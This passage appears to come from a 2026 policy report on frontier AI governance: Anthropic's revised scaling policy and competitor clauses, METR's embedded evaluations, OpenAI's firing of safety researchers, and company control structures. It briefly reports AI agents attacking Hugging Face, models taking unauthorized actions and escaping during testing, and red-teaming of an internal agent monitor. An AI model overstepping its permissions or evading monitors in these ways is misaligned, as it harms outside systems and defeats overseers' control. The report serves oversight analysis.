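Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July version makes clear that a steady overall pace of progress doesn't count as crossing it, even if the pace would have been far slower without AI's help. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of a runaway acceleration, not a steady pace. That is reasonable, but it is uncomfortable to see a company adjust a threshold it is approaching.

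The suspicion turned out to be mostly unfair in this case, because Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold anyway, based on what it expected from future models. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says the announcement came just before the company sold shares to the public. The Future of Life Institute and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing toward AI that can build itself.

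Anthropic did not have to stop when it crossed the threshold, but an outside reviewer must now examine any risk report from which the company has removed important information. Crossing the threshold also triggers measures that Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development work and having AI search them for signs of trouble. For the same threshold, Anthropic recommends a more demanding list to the whole industry, including security strong enough to keep out most government hackers, but it doesn't promise to follow that list if other companies don't.

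### Five companies, the same questions

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have similar safety frameworks. The versions published in 2025, before new laws prompted fuller ones, differed most in which dangers they covered and what they required when a model crossed a risk threshold.

Every company's safety policy covered biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI also covered hacking and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind covered all of these, plus large-scale manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Meta covered only weapons and hacking. xAI grouped its concerns under malicious use and loss of control.

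OpenAI's policy required safeguards before release for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for those with "Critical" capability. The distinction is useful because the Hugging Face attack came from models that were still in testing. Meta said it would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical-risk one until it had reduced the danger.

xAI relied more on numbers. It wanted its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests, and to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A pass mark that lets a model lie 49 percent of the time is not very ambitious, but outsiders can at least see what it is.

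On the question of who decides, the five hardly differed. Staff and sometimes outsiders gave advice, and the company's own leaders made the decision.

Several of these frameworks also took competitors' actions into account. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. To do so, it would have to say so publicly, judge that the change didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay safer than the rival. Google DeepMind warned that its own use of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

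Meta built the same idea into its thresholds by asking whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor's model would already enable it, Meta's model would fall below the threshold, even though the danger to the public could be just as great.

### Where Anthropic will wait, and where it won't

Anthropic makes three promises in an appendix that sets out its position on rivals. The appendix applies to models that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

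Anthropic says it will delay development and release if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay would last only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

If the company has strong evidence that every competitor near the frontier has catastrophic risk under control, it will match or exceed their safety, and again delay if it has to.

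If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic also pledges to make a serious effort to copy it, but in this case it "will not necessarily delay AI development and deployment".

These promises don't cover a close race with a careless rival, which models of racing predict will be the most dangerous case. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are about level, and one of the rivals is careless. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic isn't well ahead, and the second doesn't apply because not every competitor is careful. In that situation, Anthropic has promised only to copy affordable safeguards.

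The promises are narrower still because they depend on evidence that a company may not be able to get. Companies hide their progress from each other, and Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in. A company could wait a very long time for clear evidence that it is winning, or for strong evidence that all its rivals are safe.

An extra check applies if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway. The board and the trust must then explicitly approve the decision, and the company must publish what it knows about its competitors' safety and explain how this affected its judgement.

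### How the promise to pause disappeared

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was much stricter. As quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safety measures. This requirement didn't depend on what competitors did.

The early revisions kept that basic promise but loosened some of the rules around it. In its October 2024 update, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late. The same update extended the time between tests from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the old schedule had forced its staff to rush, which may well be true.

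In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its stricter security standard, ASL-3, no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied that standard to a model for the first time. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons risk came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its whole safety policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The measures for the industry were much safer, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

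The research institute GovAI had a rather negative first reaction to Anthropic's revised safety policy, but its *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company didn't weaken any safeguard it already had in place. Anthropic gave up commitments about future models, such as the promise of security strong enough to keep out most government hackers.

In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and introduced a public roadmap of safety goals. It has kept to both so far. It published risk reports in February and August, and in October it reported that it had met one of its roadmap goals almost three months early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) explains that the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Anthropic judged the system against what outside hackers had found in its bug bounties between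 April and September. But Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress, and it says the goals "are not hard commitments".

Anthropic has mostly followed its current safety policy. Critics who say it broke its commitments are usually referring to the earlier policy.

### Why the companies want a way out

Anthropic argues that total risk depends on every developer. If one company pauses and the others don't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence others. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

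The company was franker with reporters. It told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Semafor reported that an executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

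OpenAI has made a more principled version of the case. In a June 2026 report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), it argued that decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to any one lab, and that democratic governments should set the rules. This view is respectable and echoes Karpf's complaint about companies designing their own regulation. It is also convenient for OpenAI, which faces no government limit on its pace until those rules exist.

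Anthropic's argument is strong for some dangers. If five companies' models would all help a terrorist build a weapon and one company fixes its model, the terrorist will use one of the other four. The fix achieves very little, and the company loses money and perhaps customers.

The argument is much weaker for a model that its developer can't control. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm was no smaller because another company's agents might have done the same. Five uncontrolled models are more dangerous than four, so a company that restrains its own model reduces the danger whatever other companies do. A better clause would let a company relax its protections against misuse when rivals have none, but never its protections against losing control of its models.

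### What the critics say

Tegmark argues that AI companies helped create the race they now use as an excuse. He told Axios, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, that the companies had held up meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their promises into law.

A company that says it would gladly be careful if the law made everyone careful ought to be lobbying hard for such a law. Its lobbying therefore gives outsiders a good way to test whether it means what it says. Some companies do better on this test than others. Amodei writes that Anthropic has long argued for laws requiring risk assessments, and his November essay proposes speed limits on AI that improves itself.

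Other critics worry that the change undermines safety promises in general. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some of them now regard every lab's safety promises as worthless, and ask why anyone else would make such a commitment if even Anthropic can't.

In one sense, Anthropic did not break its word when it changed the policy. It had always said that it would revise the policy, it followed its own procedure, and it announced the change and gave its reasons before it had to choose between keeping the commitment and breaking it over a particular model. But when a company withdraws a commitment before it comes due, the people it was meant to protect still lose that protection.

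The old promise to pause is the sort of practice that Amodei says attracts recruits, and those who joined because of it before February 2026 can't get back the years they spent there. Future recruits will have to consider both what a company promises and how easily it can drop the promise.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul pledge, in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI promised not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds. The pledge made no exception for cases where rivals developed such models. A company can reply that it was free to let its approach evolve, but if that includes dropping the central promise, it is hard to see what the pledge ruled out.

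### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic paused more visibly after dropping the promise than before. After its models broke into outside systems, it paused some of its AI work and later resumed most of it under new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with their development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

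Since April, the policy has explicitly allowed Anthropic to pause whenever it thinks it should, even if none of the promises in the appendix apply. A defender of the new policy could say that it works, because the company saw a problem and held back without a rigid rule requiring it to.

But a company that pauses voluntarily can also decide when to resume. Under the 2023 policy, training could resume only once the required safeguards were in place, which at least gave outsiders a condition to check. If Anthropic starts releasing its most advanced models again next spring, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it did so because the models had become safer or because a competitor had released something better.

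## Outside evaluators, auditors and staff who speak up

Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's test results, internal messages and training plans to judge its reasons for resuming its releases, whenever it does. They would need similar access to check most of what developers promise.

Suppose a developer promises to devote a fifth of its computing power to safety, but could save $500 million a year by secretly devoting a tenth. If people found out, it would lose staff and customers worth $2 billion. A company that cared only about money would keep the promise if the chance of getting caught were above 25 percent, since a quarter of $2 billion is $500 million. When nobody outside can see how the chips are used, that chance is close to zero unless an employee talks. Secrecy also hurts an honest developer, because it can't prove that it kept its promise, so its rivals have no reason to relax.

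### Three ways to check a developer

Outsiders can test a model shortly before release, audit whether a company follows its own policy, or work inside the company as embedded evaluators.

| | Testing before release | Audit of a policy or risk report | Embedded evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker sees | A nearly finished model, sometimes with its written reasoning | Company documents, sometimes including unpublished ones | Staff, internal tools and data, and how the company trains its models |
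| Who pays | Donors for a nonprofit, the developer for a commercial tester | Usually the developer, unless a nonprofit does the work | Donors, in the best-known case |
| Who may publish | The checker, often after the developer reviews the text | The checker, though the developer may hold a veto | The checker, after the developer's redactions |
| Who can stop a release | The developer | The developer | The developer |

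So an evaluator can embarrass a developer but can't overrule it.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done work of all three kinds. METR's *Updates* include tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026. Such tests can reveal what a model can do, but not much about how its developer trained it or uses it internally. Some findings also stay private. Sato, who worked on METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, listed what METR had redacted, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions. METR has argued since January 2025 that testing before release isn't enough, because a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company, as Hugging Face later experienced.

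An audit starts from what the company says about itself. The closest thing to one so far is METR's series of reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which began with a pilot in 2025. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were being used, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. The finding was useful because few readers could have spotted the problem themselves. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of the report. A full audit would also check whether staff had done what the policy required, such as running every test on time.

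A company's control over publication can matter even if the company never uses it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their October review, which they based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic redacted nothing, but if it had vetoed a harsher review, the public would probably never have heard of it.

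Evaluators who work inside a company can look for problems that no test of a finished model would reveal. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March and also found several.

### Anthropic lets evaluators in

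In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

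Comparing METR to a bank supervisor is too kind to Anthropic. Bank supervisors work for the government, have a legal right to inspect a bank's records and can order it to change what it is doing. METR works at Anthropic's invitation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR does have one advantage over bank supervisors, who keep most of their findings about individual banks confidential, because it publishes as much of its findings as the company allows.

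Anthropic announced its first arrangements with outside evaluators on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got workspace and company equipment, but Anthropic kept the right to have some sensitive findings redacted. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said access isn't enough unless the evaluators have expertise and use tests that others can repeat.

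Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all endorsed Amodei's essay in principle within nine hours of its publication. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through. Berkowitz questioned whether they agreed on what embedded evaluators would be.

OpenAI has given outsiders access for specific projects. It brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. The findings from the exercise on OpenAI's monitoring system were published in October. OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR hasn't verified this. OpenAI has also promised to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

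Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which calls for an independent auditor or evaluator. METR's list of updates includes no work inside any of the three in 2026. They may have admitted other evaluators, but giving outsiders access to company systems is much harder than publicly supporting outside evaluation.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's most revealing work so far is on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and because a developer whose models improve much faster has less time to make each one safe.

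From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work began a month before Amodei made his public commitment. METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no money from Anthropic but used its models for free, mostly to analyze data.

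They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The evidence METR could publish came largely from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

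The estimate is less certain than the interval suggests. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

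Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors speed up. The missing material includes estimates of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving, and details of forecasts and of what might slow progress.

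Anthropic has a good reason for the redactions, even from the public's point of view. If it has found a way to make AI research go twice as fast, publishing the method would speed up every competitor, including the careless ones. But the redactions also protect its commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell how many of them were necessary for safety.

The gaps affect some of the most worrying conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the assessment that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly builds better AI, less than a year away. Anyone disputing that would start with the evidence on bottlenecks, but Anthropic has redacted the details.

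METR was at least free to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can judge a report much better when they know that something has been left out.

Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so partway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. In his September essay, Amodei had written that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI's risks and informing the public about them. The check could have quantified part of that claim. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, but evaluators don't have an employee's view of a company if it can choose which of its claims they examine.

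### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

On the same day, METR published a review of what Anthropic had told the public in August about automated research. Anthropic's risk report had described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR read the private version, which was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speed-up of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR worked through the private figures and found that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought calling that roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

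Anthropic's public wording was technically true, but it made the company sound further below its policy's threshold of two than its own staff believed it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

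Anthropic said the same month that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build. METR's review may have contributed to that decision, but the timing doesn't prove it, and a company about to sell shares has its own reasons to be careful about what it tells the public. The review shows that private access can reveal things a public document leaves out, because nobody could have calculated the 1.97 figure from the public version alone.

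### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Employees also see far more of a company than outsiders do. OpenAI staff, for example, warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. But a company can fire employees who speak up.

On 1 October 2026 The Wall Street Journal broke the news that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly passing confidential material to an outside safety group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). A week later the three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups denying that they had mishandled anything.

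OpenAI said that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It added that it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no details.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. He said talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no more details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting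 safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a rule about confidential information while doing honest safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell how much of each account is true without seeing the messages or the investigation's findings. OpenAI can't be expected to publish its secrets to prove that someone leaked them, but it could let an independent lawyer read the file and report whether the punishment fit the offence.

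The dismissals could do damage even if OpenAI was right. The researchers wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. If engineers think a frank answer to METR might end their careers, METR will get fewer frank answers, whatever office space and equipment it has. A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator would help because staff would no longer have to guess.

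A similar episode took place at OpenAI in 2024. The Decoder, citing Vox, reported that at least seven employees working on the safety of advanced AI had left within months, amid a loss of trust in Altman. The company had also dismissed two members of its safety team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

That May, Vox also revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. After an outcry, OpenAI dropped the practice and said it would release most former employees from the promise. In its October 2024 safety policy, Anthropic said it would not use such terms to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

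These changes let people give their opinion, but confidentiality agreements can still stop them from showing the evidence. Korbak and his colleagues could publicly accuse OpenAI of putting profit first, but their dispute with the company is over what information they shared and how. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, mainly those made to officials or managers, so an employee who reports a concern to a nonprofit evaluator may be less protected than one who reports it to a regulator.

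### Evaluators who need the company's permission

METR doesn't depend on the developers for money the way a commercial tester does. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. That is a lot for a nonprofit, though Anthropic, at its mid-2026 rate, took in that much revenue about every 13 hours. Two and a half people also can't watch a company with thousands of employees, so they have to choose a few questions and hope they are the right ones.

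Friendship and job offers can compromise evaluators too. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had been in talks about a job there, but turned down the offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict.

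Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the legal standard for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Applying the accountants' rules would make evaluators easier to trust. But few people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked or socialized with each other for years, so such strict rules might exclude most of those who could do the job. A reasonable compromise would be strict rules on money and recent employment, and disclosure of any other ties.

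In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) instead proposes that evaluators publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators' work, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, also thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute.

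This is probably the best remedy available without a new law, but it works only as far as the company allows. Six weeks after Cotra published her essay, METR's assessment of Anthropic appeared with most of its best evidence redacted. One solution would be to show the redacted parts to a second evaluator or to government scientists, who could tell the public whether they agreed with METR.

Giving evaluators more access also creates a security risk. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. An evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, so companies have a fair reason to be careful about what they share, though not to refuse access altogether.

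The hardest problem is that the company can end the arrangement. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that it has stayed independent so far. But a developer with something terrible to hide would be unlikely to invite METR in, and one that disliked a report could decline to invite it back. In November, Amodei proposed that the law require auditing and embedded evaluators at frontier companies. Until it does, evaluators have to consider how companies might respond to a harsh report. METR acknowledged in its assessment that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies.

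## Who owns and controls the companies

METR works at Anthropic only as long as Anthropic's managers want it there. The managers answer to a board of directors, which can fire the chief executive, delay a product or insist on keeping an evaluator. So it matters who chooses the directors, and whether the directors owe anything to people who own no shares.

### What directors may do for the public

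In an ordinary corporation, shareholders elect the directors, and only shareholders can remove or sue them, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. Lawyers disagree about whether directors may put the public ahead of shareholders, but in practice directors have wide discretion. A director who votes to test a model for another three months can argue that a disaster would ruin the company, and courts rarely second-guess such judgements.

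Directors have much less discretion when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because he offered far more than their advisers said the company was worth.

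A public benefit corporation gives its directors better grounds to refuse. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term good of humanity.

Directors can balance these interests without putting the public first, and a purpose this broad can justify almost any decision. A director who believes the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead could vote to rush out a model on the grounds that doing so benefits humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the Silicon Valley bubble may not ask the right questions about what counts as a public benefit.

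### Who can sue

The public can't sue directors who ignore the company's public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance that purpose against other interests, and they must own at least 2 percent of the company's shares. In a listed company, the threshold is $2 million in shares if that is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, before its listing, shareholders needed about $19 billion in stock to sue. Since the company listed in November 2026, they have needed $2 million in stock.

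Such a lawsuit would still be hard to win. Directors are safe if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. They might lose if they never discussed the public benefit, but probably not if they discussed it even briefly before choosing profit.

Ordinary boards have a duty that may prove just as useful. Delaware directors must maintain systems for monitoring risks that are "mission-critical" to the company, even if it has no public purpose. In class slides on corporate law and AI, Gadinis (2026) argues that a court verdict against a dangerous product would make consumer safety one of those risks. But directors owe this duty to the company, so it protects people outside the company only when harming them would also hurt the business.

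### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic thought public benefit status wasn't enough, because it lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. So in 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Three lawyers who helped design the trust, two who represented Anthropic at a law firm and one who taught at Yale, explain how it works in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023).

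The trust has five seats, each with a one-year term. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and the trustees now choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They hold a special share that lets them elect directors but pays them nothing, so they don't get richer when Anthropic does. They can ask the company for information, though it may withhold some, for example to protect customers' secrets.

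Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), states that the directors tied to the trust's share make up a majority of the board. But Ortutay explains that the trust elects only three of the seven directors by itself and other shareholders elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

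If the trustees want Anthropic to delay a model and Amodei refuses, they can't order the delay. They can replace their three directors with people who favor it, but three votes out of seven aren't enough. If the seventh director sides with Amodei, Anthropic releases the model.

The founders also have a special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder decisions, including the election of the three directors the trust doesn't choose. Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other co-founders control it through their own company, and any four of them can decide its vote, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The share lapses if fewer than three of the seven remain in that company for 90 days (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

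The founders' votes don't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million ordinary shares, which works out to roughly 10 percent of the company for all seven combined. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would leave them with about 2 percent. If a safety delay then cost shareholders $10 billion, the founders would together lose about $200 million, and investors couldn't vote them out.

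Anthropic's structure protects a careful chief executive very well from impatient investors, but it protects the public much less if the chief executive is careless and the other founders don't object.

### Who can change the trust

When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust, it let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted a way out if it failed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company hadn't shown the trust could do anything shareholders disliked, and hadn't published the details that would settle the question.

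Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the company's employees agree. Outside investors can no longer outvote the founders on general matters, so the power to override the trust seems to have moved from those investors to people who work at Anthropic. This is an improvement if the danger is greedy investors, but not if it is people at Anthropic convincing themselves to do something reckless, in which case the change makes things worse.

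Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view. The first five included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group. The current four are a health charity's chief executive, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. None of these four made a career in AI safety. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus.

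The trust exists for a purpose and has no beneficiaries. Only the company and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce it and make the trustees do their job.

### The foundation that controls OpenAI

OpenAI's nonprofit has more power over its business than Anthropic's trust has over Anthropic. It nearly lost that power. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate nonprofit that would do charitable work with no explicit connection to AI safety, according to Not For Private Gain's *November Update*. The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent more than a year reviewing its plans. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring of October 2025 on conditions that included these:

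- Only the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the business's directors.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's safety committee can require precautions or stop a release.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors had to be people who didn't also sit on the business's board.
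- The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before restricting its own rights over the business.

The first condition comes from Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*, the fourth from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and the others from Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. Senior managers of the business must also report quarterly to both attorneys general on progress towards the mission.

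The second condition requires much more than balancing. If a delay would cost $5 billion and make a model slightly safer, Anthropic's directors may weigh the cost against the added safety, whereas OpenAI's are supposed to ignore the cost. If OpenAI's directors don't ignore it, the attorneys general can go to court on the public's behalf. Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so no official has a comparable role there.

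On paper, OpenAI has the better safeguards, but nearly every Foundation director also sits on the business's board, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Directors who approved a launch for the business are unlikely to veto it for the Foundation, and two independent directors don't change that much. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

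The Foundation also gains financially when OpenAI's value rises, a conflict of interest that Anthropic's trustees don't have. The Foundation's equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

Weissman's criticism now looks a little too strong. The chair of the safety committee has testified that it twice formally requested a delay, which is the closest either company's overseers are known to have come to overruling its managers on safety. But these were requests rather than orders, the committee can act only on what it knows, and a veto over releases doesn't help when models escape during testing, as they did in the Hugging Face attack.

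### Google, Meta and xAI

The other three American developers have no trust or foundation above the board. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, have long held a slim majority of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta. Musk heads SpaceX, which owns xAI. When Google listed in 2004, its prospectus prominently featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which Ortutay notes wasn't legally binding.

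xAI began as a public benefit corporation in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported the following year. The status is therefore only as durable as the owners' wish to keep it, unless someone else can block the change.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Must directors weigh a public purpose? | Who can enforce it in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The trust chooses three, shareholders (mainly the founders) three, and the seventh needs both sides | Yes | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
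| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Yes, and on safety it comes before profit | Two attorneys general, as well as shareholders |
| Google | Shareholders, with the two founders holding most votes | No | Nobody |
| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most votes | No | Nobody |
| xAI | Its parent company, SpaceX | No | Nobody |

Founder control can benefit the public. Zuckerberg could order a year of extra testing, and Meta's other shareholders could not outvote him. In that respect, Meta is more like Anthropic than its reputation suggests. The difference is that Zuckerberg has not promised to use his control this way, and every Meta director owes their seat to him.

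### The board that fired Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its greatest power and fired the CEO, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and the directors most concerned about safety soon lost their seats.

OpenAI's board had the legal right to fire Sam Altman, but its power depended on the company surviving, and the employees could take their expertise to Microsoft. The directors had also told the public very little about their reasons, which made it hard for anyone to take their side. Some of them later testified that Altman had misled them. If they had explained this in detail on the first day, they might have kept more of the staff, though it is unlikely they would have kept most of them.

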